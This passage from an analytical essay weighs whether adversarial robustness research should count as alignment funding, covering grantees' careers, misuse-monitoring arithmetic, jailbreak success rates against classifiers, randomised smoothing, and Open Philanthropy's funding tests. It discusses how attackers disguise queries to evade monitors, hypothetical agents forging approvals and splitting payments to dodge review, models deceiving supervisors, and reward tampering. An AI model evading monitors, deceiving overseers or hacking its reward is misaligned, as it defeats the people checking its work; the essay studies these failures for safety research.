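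Santurkar and Tsipras also joined OpenAI. The biography for Santurkar's 2023 talk there, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, describes her job as building safe and reliable models. The other four stayed in universities. Song works on both AI and computer security, Jia on language and Xie on vision. Schmidt helped build LAION-5B, a public collection of nearly six billion captioned images for training models. That is general machine learning, and someone worried about rapid progress in AI might count it as capability work.

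The clearest moves into safety are among the students. Saachi Jain, who did a PhD with Mądry, leads OpenAI's safety training team, whose research includes studying deception by models and teaching models to reason about safety. Andy Zou, a doctoral student of Kolter's who earlier studied with Song, mentors for MATS, a fellowship programme that trains people for AI safety research, and his page there, *Andy Zou*, lists AI safety as his interest. Dan Hendrycks, who also studied with Song, led the 2021 agenda that gave robustness its own heading and later founded the Center for AI Safety. But another of Mądry's students, who had worked on robust and reliable machine learning, describes his job at OpenAI simply as working on large language models.

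Three of the eight recipients took jobs with some formal safety responsibility, and one of those three then spent time on capabilities. None of the eight clearly switched to studying models with goals of their own. This is a small case series with an obvious bias, since people who end up on OpenAI's board attract news coverage that students who leave for a bank don't. It can show that robustness labs sometimes produce safety researchers, but not how often or whether the grants contributed.

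### Room for ten thousand people

Aidan O'Gara made a different argument, about people, in the discussion below his post *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2023). He expected AI safety to grow to perhaps 10,000 people by the end of the decade, and he worried that it was concentrating on a few directions, mainly interpretability and scalable oversight, that couldn't absorb so many newcomers. A direction that an organisation with a dozen researchers wouldn't choose could still deserve a place in a field that large. Someone has to prepare such directions before the newcomers arrive, by writing agendas and adding the subject to courses.

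O'Gara wanted robustness to "count" as useful safety research, but he did not say it was the best choice for any particular person. He thought it should take up no more than 5% or 10% of safety-focused researchers' work at the time. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people were doing technical AI safety work, so O'Gara's limit would have allowed 30 to 60 of them to work on robustness.

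His argument supports funding a variety of research more than funding robustness in particular. Newcomers can also work on AI control or study deliberately misaligned models, and both fields have grown since he wrote. Robustness already had plenty of researchers, as Carlini's list of 9,000 papers shows. But O'Gara also thought that a few safety-minded researchers could draw others to the subject and point them towards more useful problems. That is a more promising reason to fund robustness, because a small grant could then influence a lot of work that somebody else pays for. For the same reason, funders should prefer projects that other researchers are likely to copy, such as a better test or a more realistic threat.

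### Would they have come anyway?

These researchers might have made the same career moves without the grants. Machine learning researchers became excited about language models soon after Open Philanthropy paid out the money, and AI companies were hiring. Carlini spent those years at Google and moved to Anthropic in 2025, so at least one prominent robustness researcher ended up at an AI company by another route. Two corporate fellowships supported Jain's PhD, according to Jain's homepage. Zou's other adviser at Berkeley was Jacob Steinhardt, who had helped write the 2016 safety agenda, so Zou had a route into safety that didn't depend on Song's grant.

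A fair comparison with other ways of training researchers has to subtract the people who would have come anyway:

$$\text{cost per additional researcher}=\frac{C}{N\,(p-q)}$$

- $C$ is what the programme costs.
- $N$ is the number of people it trains.
- $p$ is the share of them who end up in alignment research.
- $q$ is the share who would have ended up there without the programme.

The grants to Mądry, Kolter, Tsipras, Schmidt, Xie and Jia came to about $3.4 million. Nobody has published the other numbers needed to compare them with a fellowship programme, so the ones here are invented to show how the comparison works. Suppose the grants trained 15 people, and five went into alignment, three of whom would have done so anyway. That makes two additional researchers, at $1.7 million each. Now suppose a fellowship programme spends the same money on 68 places at $50,000 each, and raises the share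 who go into alignment from 50% to 60%. It adds about seven researchers, at about $500,000 each, even though half of its fellows would have gone into alignment anyway.

The comparison slightly undervalues the grants, because they also paid for research. On these numbers, the grants and the fellowships would be equally good value if the research alone were worth $2.4 million to alignment. A donor who believes the helper-model argument might accept that figure. Someone who values the grants mainly for the people they train should probably fund the fellowships.

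The two routes also depend on each other. A fellowship lasting a few months needs experienced mentors, and a doctorate in robustness can produce one, as it seems to be doing with Zou. It can also produce a grantmaker. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which advertises a fellowship with the funder's own staff, lists Max Nadeau among its mentors. Before he became a programme officer at Coefficient Giving, Nadeau did research on robustness and interpretability, including a 2021 paper with Casper that used adversarial images to find wrong associations a classifier had learned. His team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, so a career like his could matter more to alignment than most papers in this area.

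Direct routes into the field have become much more common, however. According to the same advertisement, applicants should have some knowledge of technical AI safety, which they can show through earlier safety mentorship programmes or work at a safety organisation. Few people had either in 2020, and MATS ran its first cohort only in the winter of 2021–22. When Open Philanthropy began funding robustness labs, supporting a professor willing to work on anything near safety was one of the few ways to get more doctoral students into the area. A donor in 2026 has better options, so the training argument is weaker than it was when Open Philanthropy made most of these grants.

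## The case that robustness research mainly improves products and prevents misuse

Some alignment researchers thought the field was overselling itself even while those grants were going out. Alex Ray, who was at OpenAI around that time and helped write its 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, recalled whole rooms of research posters about attacks and defences limited to tiny input changes. Nearly all the posters claimed to help with AI safety, alignment, robustness or generalisation, Ray wrote, and "basically all of them were basically wrong". The remark appears in a series of short notes on the Alignment Forum and probably dates from around the start of 2022, since other notes in the series discuss projects that Redwood Research and ARC announced in late 2021.

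Ray thought the research had some place in the machine learning toolkit but objected to its label. Critics who agree with Ray can accept that robustness research makes products more reliable and helps keep criminals from using them, while doubting that it does much to stop a model from having the wrong goals.

### Visible errors and invisible ones

Ray's main argument was that adversarial training is primarily a way to make a model more capable. A team finds inputs on which its model makes mistakes, trains on them, and the mistakes go away. But the team can't fix mistakes it can't see, so those remain.

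Suppose a language model can fail in 100 different ways and its developers can find 80 of them. After training removes those 80, the next round of tests finds no failures, even though the other 20 are still there. Users get a much better product, but someone worried about a single catastrophic failure has learned very little, and may be worse off if the company relaxes because of the test results.

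Methods that stop one attack also tend not to stop another. O'Gara collected figures that illustrate this. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues got Claude 2 to misbehave in 2.1% of attempts with one automated attack, while another from the same year succeeded 61% of the time. The tests weren't identical, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a developer who had run only the first would have badly misjudged how easily the model could be attacked.

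Ray also offered a conjecture, calling it wild. Ordinary training removes normal errors but creates adversarial weaknesses that the untrained network didn't have, and adversarial training might similarly remove some weaknesses while adding others of a different kind. Ray didn't know whether the total number of weaknesses would fall and was willing to accept whatever a good measurement showed. If it does fall, training against a strong enough adversary that searches a wide enough range of inputs could eventually produce a model that nobody can exploit, which is roughly what Christiano hoped for from his game. Many of these methods also need a lot of computing power, which would put a careful developer at a disadvantage.

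The claim about capabilities fits chatbots better than it fits the posters. The CIFAR10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist small pixel changes classified about 87% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with about 95% for an ordinary network. A company would accept that loss only if it expected such attacks, and *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, suggests that most companies shouldn't expect them. It compares the field to cryptanalysis in the 1990s and warns that although complex mathematical attacks make good academic papers, attackers are likely to get into most machine learning systems through insecure software.

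Progress has also been slow, as Carlini complained, even though Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) regard resistance to small perturbations as a "toy" problem. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, they blame the slow progress partly on poor testing. So the work on the posters may have done less for products than Ray's argument implies, but the criticism of it as alignment research doesn't depend on those product benefits.

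Ray also worried about Redwood's attempt to train a language model never to continue a story with someone getting hurt. Ray pointed out that a model can build a forbidden idea out of permitted ones. For example, a model that can write about people and about cutting food with a knife has what it needs to write about a stabbing. Ray preferred to let the model learn the full range of human writing and then teach it which contexts make certain things inappropriate. This was also a conjecture, though Ray thought someone could test it.

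A commenter who shared Redwood's aim replied that the goal was a model that never deliberately tries to kill everyone, even though it could, and not a model that lacked the idea. The commenter saw avoiding injuries in fiction as just an arbitrary rule to practise on. That seems a fair answer, because alignment is about what a model tries to do, not what it can imagine. But it doesn't answer Ray's first argument, that Redwood could only train on the failures it managed to find.

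### What a certificate guarantees

Certified robustness avoids that problem within its limits, because the guarantee doesn't depend on anyone finding the right attack. This makes it a good test of Ray's criticism. If developers learn little about alignment even from a proof of robustness, then poor testing of defences isn't the only problem.

The best-known method is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It works like this:

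1. Make many copies of an image and add random noise to every pixel value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Run the classifier on all the copies and answer with the label that comes up most often.
3. From the count, calculate $p$, a lower bound on the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy that label.
4. If $p$ is more than one half, the answer stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

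$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, so a share $p$ of the area under the curve lies below the point $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations above the mean. $R$ is the certified radius. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which range from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright).

To see why the formula works, imagine the noisy copies as a cloud around the original image. The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary, with the top label on one side, lying directly in the attacker's path. If a share $p$ of the cloud is on the correct side, the boundary must be $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the centre. When the attacker moves the image a distance $r$ towards the boundary, the whole cloud moves with it, and the share still on the correct side becomes

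$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

That share stays above one half, and the label stays the same, as long as $r$ is smaller than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 2.33 and $R$ is about 1.16. To be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.99, the developer needs about 690 noisy copies that all get the same label. Larger certificates need many more. *RRISE* (2026) reports that Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 copies for each image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and that certifying 50,000 images this way takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. The guarantee holds only with high probability, because $p$ is estimated from random samples. *LipNeXt* (2026) says such methods usually keep the rate of false certificates below 0.1%, but argues that this is still too high where security is critical.

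A radius of 1.16 is too small to cover some minor changes to an image. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of √3, or about 1.73. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, moving every value by one 8-bit step, which is about what Goodfellow and colleagues did to the panda, is a change of about 1.52. The classifier might still give the same label after either change, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that. Taking more samples doesn't help much, since the radius would only rise to about 1.9 even if 100,000 copies all got the same label. Adding more noise can raise it further, but also makes the picture harder to classify.

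The certificate also doesn't show that the label is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that it gives a safe distance to the nearest input with a different label, even if the current label is wrong. They imagine a useless classifier that gives every image the same label with a probability of 0.75. At $\sigma=0.5$, its certified radius would be about 0.34 for every image. An image that an attacker has already altered can also get a certificate, for the wrong label. Cullen and colleagues add that publishing certificates may help attackers by showing where not to search.

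A classifier's certified radius can increase while its accuracy falls. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) reports that this sometimes happened in tests on bird photographs when random noise flipped more of the intermediate concepts the classifier relied on.

For alignment, the larger gap is that the formula doesn't refer to what a system is trying to do. If an agent had learned to hide its mistakes from its developers, certifying its decisions would guarantee that small changes to its inputs don't stop it from hiding them. Robustness makes behaviour stable, which is good only if the behaviour was good to begin with. Certificates can still be relevant to alignment, since Ono and colleagues used a related calculation to reduce reward hacking. But the alignment benefit came from what they applied the calculation to, and a certificate for an image classifier has no such benefit of its own.

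### Misuse and the word "count"

Misuse prevention is a more natural use for robustness because it involves an actual attacker. O'Gara made this case in December 2023, noting that researchers had mostly discussed robustness as a tool for scalable oversight and had paid less attention to catastrophic misuse. He worried mainly that future models would help people make biological weapons. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but jailbreaks still worked, and a decade of research gave him little reason to expect a quick solution.

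O'Gara's argument had two conditions. The most dangerous models would have to be closed, because anyone who can download a model can retrain it to stop refusing. People who wanted to misuse a closed model would also need access to it. He expected both conditions to be true for the next few years. He also wanted companies to remove dangerous information from training data, governments to hold companies liable for harm, and society to prepare better for pandemics and cyberattacks.

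O'Gara said that robustness should "count" as safety research, which is a weaker claim than saying it counts as alignment. A model that refuses to help a terrorist, however cleverly the terrorist asks, may be doing exactly what its developers want, but the bad intentions are the terrorist's. Someone could accept everything O'Gara said and still leave robustness research out of a total for alignment funding, much as Open Philanthropy later separated safety from security.

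### Catching a user who needs a hundred answers

Greenblatt agreed with most of O'Gara's post but thought companies could prevent a lot of misuse without making any single model much harder to jailbreak. With some help from Shlegeris, he expanded his reply into Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*.

For biology, he proposed removing the dangerous material from the main model's training data and offering a separate model to customers who need it. Those customers would have to show identification and pay perhaps five times as much. Several different AI monitors would check their conversations. Some might see only the question and others only the answer. Human experts would read the most suspicious conversations, and the company would ban anyone attempting bioterrorism and report them to the police. It would also ban people for attempting a jailbreak, so attackers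 couldn't keep trying until something worked.

The monitors in this plan can be surprisingly bad. Greenblatt assumed that a would-be bioterrorist needs many hours of expert help, which he simplified to 100 queries. If the monitors catch each harmful query with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of catching a user who makes $n$ such queries is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With $q=5\%$ and $n=100$, this is $1-0.95^{100}$, or about 99.4%. Greenblatt assumed the company could afford to have people read only 0.1% of all queries. A random 0.1% sample would catch each harmful query 0.1% of the time, so his monitors need to be only 50 times better than chance to reach 5%.

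The result depends heavily on both numbers:

| Chance of catching each query | 1 query | 10 queries | 30 queries | 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 79% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

The plan works much less well if a few very good answers would be enough to make bioterrorism much easier. Greenblatt thought that help from 1 to 30 queries probably wouldn't do that, but said that it might be a crux.

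Large numbers of attackers are another difficulty. If 200 people tried, each with a 99.4% chance of getting caught, there would still be about a 70% chance that at least one would succeed. Greenblatt's answer was that the company would notice the ones who got caught, and would shut the service down or pay for much better monitoring once the police had more than three investigations open.

The formula also assumes that catching one query is independent of catching the next, which can fail when monitors aren't robust. Suppose one attacker in ten finds a disguise that reduces the chance of detection to 0.1% per query, and reuses it every time. The company will catch only about 10% of those attackers, and the share of all attackers it catches will fall from 99.4% to about 90%. Using several different monitors makes such a disguise harder to find, as do the bans, but both measures work partly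 because each monitor is somewhat robust. Greenblatt thought models were probably already robust enough in 2023, though he agreed that more robustness would help considerably.

O'Gara replied that weak monitors would make the plan either expensive or unreliable. He estimated the cost of having people read every message. A ChatGPT subscriber paying $20 a month might send 300 messages, which would take an hour and a quarter to read at 15 seconds each. At wages of $5 to $15 an hour, that would cost $6.25 to $18.75, or about a third to nearly all of the subscription. Monitors that discarded 99% of messages could cut that cost by 99%, but this would be safe only if attackers couldn't fool the monitors.

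Greenblatt had never proposed reading everything, so this addressed a more demanding plan than his. O'Gara accepted that the monitoring Greenblatt needed was probably possible already. He still worried that attacks would improve, especially against models that accept images, and wanted defences with some margin. Greenblatt was less concerned about images, because a monitor can ignore the image and check whether the written answer is dangerous. By the end they largely agreed that simple monitoring could work well against misuse and that better robustness would make it cheaper. O'Gara also noted that nobody had publicly built or tested the full system.

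They differed more on priorities. Greenblatt thought that, for most people, working to prevent misuse was less valuable than working to prevent misaligned AI from taking over. Cybercrime and mass persuasion would take so many queries that society would probably notice and restrict access before the damage became extreme. Redwood Research also expected the solutions to misuse and misalignment to be mostly separate. Work on layered monitoring should still transfer well to AI control, because the monitors are helper models that a company could use to monitor its own AI as well as its customers.

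### Safeguards in 2026

Developers have since built much of what Greenblatt described. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model in May 2025 with extra protections, described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Classifiers read questions and answers as they appear and block a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic also uses further monitoring, rewards people who report jailbreaks, and has a process for fixing the weaknesses found. OpenAI added a comparable system to ChatGPT agent two months later. One model picks out conversations about biology, and a second checks more closely whether an answer is safe to give. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* confirms that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their models would help people make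 such weapons.

The systems work much better than refusal training alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues attacked a Claude model with a large set of automatically written jailbreaks, which succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. With the classifiers, the model refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and was about 24% more expensive to run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer design that sends only suspicious conversations to the more compute-intensive classifier. It needs about a fortieth as much computing as the paper's baseline and refuses about 0.05% of ordinary requests. Much of the cost problem that concerned O'Gara has therefore turned out to be solvable, largely through the kind of research he wanted more people to do.

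Determined experts can still get past safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute reported finding jailbreaks that worked across a range of harmful requests in every system it tested. But finding one for biological misuse took more than seven hours in a recent model, compared with ten minutes in a model released six months earlier. That is a big obstacle for an amateur but a modest one for a professional. These safeguards don't help with models that people can download and run themselves, as Greenblatt and O'Gara both acknowledged.

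Classifiers that stop dangerous answers from reaching users are probably the best practical result of robustness research, and they mainly prevent misuse. They don't change the model that wrote the answers. Companies also have their own reasons to pay for this work, since a disaster involving their product would be terrible for business.

### When a trained rule gives way

People who would count jailbreak research as alignment can reasonably reply that jailbreaks test how well a developer's training works. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests in much the same way they train it to be honest and to accept correction. If the model stops refusing as soon as someone rephrases a request, the training didn't work as well as it seemed to, and the developer should worry about the model's honesty and willingness to accept correction too. That result matters even if no criminal ever uses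 the product.

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini described the alignment problem similarly. He said it is easy to make a model look aligned, because GPT-4 will decline to explain how to end all humans when asked directly but will answer many other versions of the question. He also thought that image attacks pointed to something fundamental about machine learning, even though nobody has a reason to make a classifier mistake a cat for guacamole.

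Stanislav Fort went further in the title of a 2024 post, listed in LessWrong's *Adversarial Training* index, calling solving adversarial attacks in computer vision "a baby version of general AI alignment". The comparison is partly apt because in both cases a system has learned something close to what people wanted, and the difference shows up only on unusual inputs. But the most worrying alignment failures involve a system that makes plans, which an image classifier does not do.

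Even for language models, what a jailbreak shows depends on why it worked. A pharmacist who accepts a convincing forged prescription hasn't abandoned the rule against selling drugs without one. Similarly, a model that believes a false story about why a user needs information may still be following its rule. The failure is much more troubling if the model recognises the request as forbidden and helps anyway.

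Layered safeguards can hide how the model itself behaves. Suppose two products each give a harmful answer in 1% of attacks. In the first, the model produces a harmful answer in half of attacks, and a separate classifier blocks 98% of those answers. The second has no classifier, and its model produces a harmful answer in only 1% of attacks. A terrorist would find the two products equally hard to misuse, but they are very different to someone studying alignment, because the first model's training fails in half of attacks. Researchers would have to test that model without its classifier to find this out.

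Ray's point about visible errors applies here too. Once a company has trained a model on all the known jailbreaks, a good score on them is much weaker evidence about whether the model would keep its other rules. The argument from evidence therefore supports paying people to find and explain new failures more than paying them to block old ones. A grant to study when a model knowingly breaks a rule it was trained to follow can reasonably count as alignment funding, while a grant to build a better filter for customers' questions is mostly misuse prevention, even if the same laboratory does both and publishes the results together.

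## The case for counting only some robustness projects

One laboratory can do both kinds of work, so a funder can't decide what to count by the laboratory's field. The funder could instead classify each project by the failure it studies. Grants for research on why an assistant lies to its developers would then count as alignment funding, while grants for research on why a classifier mislabels a panda would not, even if both groups call their work adversarial robustness.

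The fullest statement of this position is Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), a request for technical proposals that offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 research areas. The funder was especially concerned that AI systems might accidentally develop goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. Yet the first of its five groups of research areas was "adversarial machine learning", and it marked four of the five areas in that group as favourites. It thought developers couldn't be sure that catastrophic failures were unlikely unless one team defended a model's safety rules and another looked for ways to break them.

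Open Philanthropy's guide to the 21 areas, *TAIS RFP* (2025), sets out explicit tests and gives reasons for most of them, so an analyst could apply the same tests to other funders' grants. However, Open Philanthropy wasn't trying to define alignment spending, and it warned that the list of areas leaned towards subjects its grant evaluators knew.

### Mistakes and competent violations

The most distinctive test is whether a project studies competent violations, in which a model skilfully pursues a goal that its developers have forbidden. For example, developers might train a bank's agent never to send money without the customer's approval. An agent that sends money because it misread an email as approval has made a mistake, whereas one that forges the approval, splits the payment to avoid a review, and tries another account when the bank blocks the first has committed a competent violation.

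Open Philanthropy wanted to see a model pursue a goal over several steps or in several versions of a situation. Jailbreak research usually checks only whether the model complied or refused. The funder acknowledged that there is no clear boundary between pursuing a goal and making a mistake, but it cared about the difference because it expected mistakes to go away as developers made their models more capable.

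It also thought competent violations might be easier to rule out, and referred applicants to an argument by Daniel Ziegler of Redwood Research. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Ziegler (posting as dmz, 2022) looked back at a Redwood project that used a classifier to reject story continuations in which someone was injured. The classifier could fail just because it didn't recognize that someone had been hurt. A bigger model would have done better, but researchers wouldn't have learned much about alignment from it.

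Ziegler suggested counting only vividly described injuries as failures, and training the model that writes the story instead of a separate classifier. A model too weak to describe an injury vividly would then almost never fail, and a model that could describe one should also be able to learn not to, because avoiding the failure takes no extra skill.

The prediction that mistakes will fade is more doubtful. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides models' errors into bias, which is consistent across repeated runs of the same task, and variance, which isn't. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger models in one family made fewer errors overall. But on the hardest questions, the share from variance stayed level or rose with size, although that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures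 to resemble industrial accidents more often than the consistent pursuit of a bad goal.

Their measure doesn't separate mistakes from competent violations, though. Take a task that an agent either passes or fails, and let $p$ be the share of runs it passes. With squared error, as in their coding experiment, the total error is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$, and the variance is $p(1-p)$. The share of error that comes from variance is therefore

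$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p}=p.$$

An agent that sabotages one run in 20 and passes the rest has $p=0.95$, so 95% of its error counts as variance even though every failure was deliberate. The paper does give good reason to doubt that accidents will disappear from long, difficult tasks. If they don't, reliability research will be more valuable than Open Philanthropy assumed, but that won't make it alignment research.

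### Trained rules, ordinary inputs and single models

Open Philanthropy preferred to study rules that developers had trained into a model over rules written in its prompt. A shop might tell its chatbot in a prompt not to discuss competitors. If a customer gets around that instruction, the failure shows something about how the model handles conflicting text, but little about whether training can give a model lasting rules. The funder wanted evidence about training, so it also preferred clear breaches, where the model did something developers had tried to forbid. A breach of an ambiguous rule might only show that the developers hadn't decided what to forbid.

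It also gave more weight to failures that nobody had tried to cause, which it called safety, than to deliberate attacks, which it called security. Security in this sense includes a user jailbreaking a model, which the 2016 agenda would have called abuse. It gave no separate argument for this preference, but the preference fits its main concern. The user who jailbreaks a model usually supplies the harmful goal, so the model's compliance is weaker evidence of what it would do on its own.

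Somebody still has to decide which inputs are ordinary. The guide suggests searching records of real use with the attackers removed, or using text with low perplexity, meaning text a language model can easily predict. The second method would treat some attacks as ordinary, since a jailbreak written as a fluent, believable story could also have low perplexity.

The remaining test favours making a single model safer over putting filters around it. Open Philanthropy argued that monitors have defects too, and that a human attacker or the monitored model itself might learn to evade them. It wanted models that never try to break the rules. The classifiers that now keep dangerous answers from reaching users would fail this test however well they worked.

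These tests are not a single checklist. Some are conditions of eligibility and others are only preferences, and they differ between research areas:

| Test | Jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment | Backdoored models | Alternatives to adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent violations over mistakes | Required | Preferred, for new backdoors | Preferred |
| Trained rules over prompted rules | Preferred | Not listed | Not listed |
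| Unintended failures over attacks | Preferred | Not listed | Not listed |
| A safer model over added filters | Not listed | Not listed | Required |

For defences against backdoors, the funder preferred methods that detect a trigger while the model is running. It thought that removing a backdoor, or working out the trigger from the model's parameters, was valuable but too difficult to be a priority. A detector that would be ineligible as an alternative to adversarial training could therefore be what the funder wanted as a backdoor defence.

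### Five invented projects

An analyst who used the tests to sort grants would have to combine their results. The table below shows how five made-up projects would do on all four tests, and the final column gives most weight to the eligibility rules.

| Project | Competent violation? | Trained rule? | Unintended failure? | Makes the model itself safer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A certificate for image classifiers | No | No | No | Depends on the method | Fails |
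| A prompt-injection filter | Often | Usually not | No | No | Fails |
| A jailbreak benchmark for agents | If the tasks take several steps | Yes | No | Not a defence | Arguable |
| Latent adversarial training | Depends on the behaviour | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Passes |
| A search for ordinary inputs that trigger deception | If the deception is sustained | Yes | Yes | Not a defence | Passes |

The certificate does not count, because a wrong label is a mistake and the relevant areas concern language models. If it uses randomised smoothing, it may not even make the model itself safer, since the noise and voting are outside the classifier. The nearest match among the 21 areas is theoretical work on how neural networks generalise, where the guide mentions theories of adversarial robustness. An applicant would have to show that the theory could apply to systems like language models.

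The filter is a closer case than the table suggests. An agent that follows a hidden order to steal a password may do it very competently, and according to the guide, its competence test is similar to measures used in prompt-injection research. But the filter works outside the agent and deals with deliberate attacks. If the same team trained the agent to ignore orders in web pages, the project would be arguable, because it would pass the single-model test and involve a trained rule.

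A jailbreak benchmark can be eligible even though it involves deliberate attacks on the model. One of the guide's example projects is a harder and more realistic version of AgentHarm, an existing set of harmful tasks for agents. Open Philanthropy had heard that models are easier to jailbreak when a task looks fake, for example because it mentions a "John Doe". A benchmark would meet the competence rule if it recorded whether an agent finished a forbidden task over many steps, but not if it recorded only whether a chatbot answered a forbidden question. Whether the improved AgentHarm counts as alignment depends on how much weight the analyst gives to the preference for unintended failures.

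Latent adversarial training passes most easily, since the guide recommends it by name. Ordinary adversarial training generalises poorly when developers apply it to language models, in the funder's view, and makes them less capable. Because the latent version searches among activations, nobody has to find a successful jailbreak first. The search usually stays within a fixed distance $\varepsilon$ of activations that the model has really produced:

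$$\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\delta$ is the change. The trouble is that an input that causes rare, terrible behaviour may produce activations well outside that distance. The guide suggests stretching the search region to match how activations naturally vary, which one could write as

$$\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta\le c,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the model's real activations and $c$ sets the size of the region. Suppose activations typically vary by 10 in one direction and by 0.1 in another. With $\varepsilon=1$, the original search covers only a tenth of the normal variation in the first direction but goes ten times too far in the second. The stretched region allows changes in proportion to both. A grant for this work would pass on its design, before anyone knew whether the method could restrain a model with hidden goals.

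The search for deception most clearly counts as alignment work. The guide proposes studying situations in which models seem to deceive their supervisors without being prompted to. Researchers could change parts of the input to find what triggers the deception, check whether the model is only playing a role, and see whether it keeps up the lie. A single false statement wouldn't be enough to show deception. This project also looks the least like traditional robustness research, because researchers look for problems in ordinary inputs rather than attacking the model.

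Applying the tests more widely gives some odd results. In a separate area on reward hacking, Open Philanthropy required the exploited errors to come from human raters and said it wasn't interested in merely showing that a learned reward model can be hacked. Bukharin and colleagues' experiments on hardening reward models would not qualify there, although they are among the best examples of robustness research that helps alignment. But the adversarial machine learning group includes methods for making models forget dangerous information, partly to prevent misuse such as bioterrorism.

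Someone with a narrower idea of alignment would count even fewer projects. When Open Philanthropy (2025) posted the guide on the Alignment Forum, one commenter welcomed it but was sad to see so little about building systems that do what their developers intend. Of the five areas in the adversarial group, only alternatives to adversarial training seemed directly relevant to the commenter. Most of the others were evaluation or basic science that might be useful later. On that view, the search for deception would be valuable safety research but wouldn't itself make a system aligned.

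### A formal line through robustness

*The Hammer and the Nuke*, a single-author online essay, tries to draw the line mathematically. It concentrates on wireheading, a failure in which an AI system gets a high reward by tampering with whatever records the reward. The system is then attacking its own reward channel.

Let $R$ be the reward that the developers meant to give, and let $\nu$ be the amount by which the recorded reward differs from it. In the usual robustness problem, an outside attacker chooses $\nu$ to hurt the system:

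$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{N}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t(R_t+\nu_t)\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's policy, $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of changes the attacker can make, $t$ counts time steps, and $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. A system that can tamper with its own reward has a different problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \max_{\nu\in\mathcal{N}_{\pi}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t(R_t+\nu_t)\Big].$$

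The minimum has become a maximum because the system benefits from the change. The set $\mathcal{N}_{\pi}$ now depends on the policy, since the system's own actions determine which kinds of tampering are possible.

A robot might get a reward of 1 for each room it cleans, but be able to send an electrical pulse that makes the record read 100. Training it against an attacker who lowers the record might teach it to keep cleaning anyway, but wouldn't teach it to leave the record alone. The essay therefore excludes empirical adversarial training from the robustness research that makes structural progress on alignment. It includes research on policies guaranteed to take the same actions whatever the reward channel contains, and lists randomised smoothing among the methods that produce such guarantees. The essay argues that a system with this guarantee would have no reason to tamper, because tampering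 wouldn't change its behaviour.

That last step doesn't follow. A robot that sends the pulse at every opportunity also acts the same for every state of the reward channel, so it meets the author's definition. It collects 100 instead of 1, so training on the recorded reward would favour it. Something else has to stop training from rewarding the pulse. Existing certificates also cover only small changes to an input, and a jump in the record from 1 to 100 isn't small.

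The author acknowledges several other gaps. A system that never tampers could still pursue a badly written reward. Nobody knows how to specify exactly which parts of the physical world make up the reward channel. A powerful system might rewrite its own parameters or build a successor, and the model covers neither case. The mathematics might also be too hard to use in practice. The author claims that research on this kind of invariance is necessary for alignment in the limit, provided that others work out how to identify the reward channel and prevent other kinds of tampering.

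The essay and the 2025 request agree that ordinary adversarial training isn't enough, but disagree about what to fund instead. The essay favours certificates, to which Open Philanthropy did not give a separate area. Open Philanthropy favoured latent adversarial training, which the essay would exclude because it is an empirical method. They disagree partly because the essay is about a system that seizes its reward, while the request is mostly about models that break their developers' rules on rare inputs. Classifying projects by the failure they address won't settle which ones count as alignment until people agree on which failures matter.

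If each of the five invented projects received $200,000, counting by field would give an alignment total of $1 million. The request's tests would give $400,000, or $600,000 with the jailbreak benchmark. The essay's criterion would count only the certificate, for $200,000, and doesn't clearly apply to the two projects that look for failures without fixing them. An analyst has better reason to use the request's tests, because they concern things researchers can observe in current models and because the essay's main inference is flawed.

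### Rewording and shared methods

Any such rule gives applicants a reason to describe their work differently. A team that planned to make chatbots harder to jailbreak could easily say instead that it was studying how reliably developers can instil rules. The first stage of the 2025 request was only a 300-word statement. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a later version of the call, kept the form open for three extra months for applicants whom the funder had told to "revise and resubmit".

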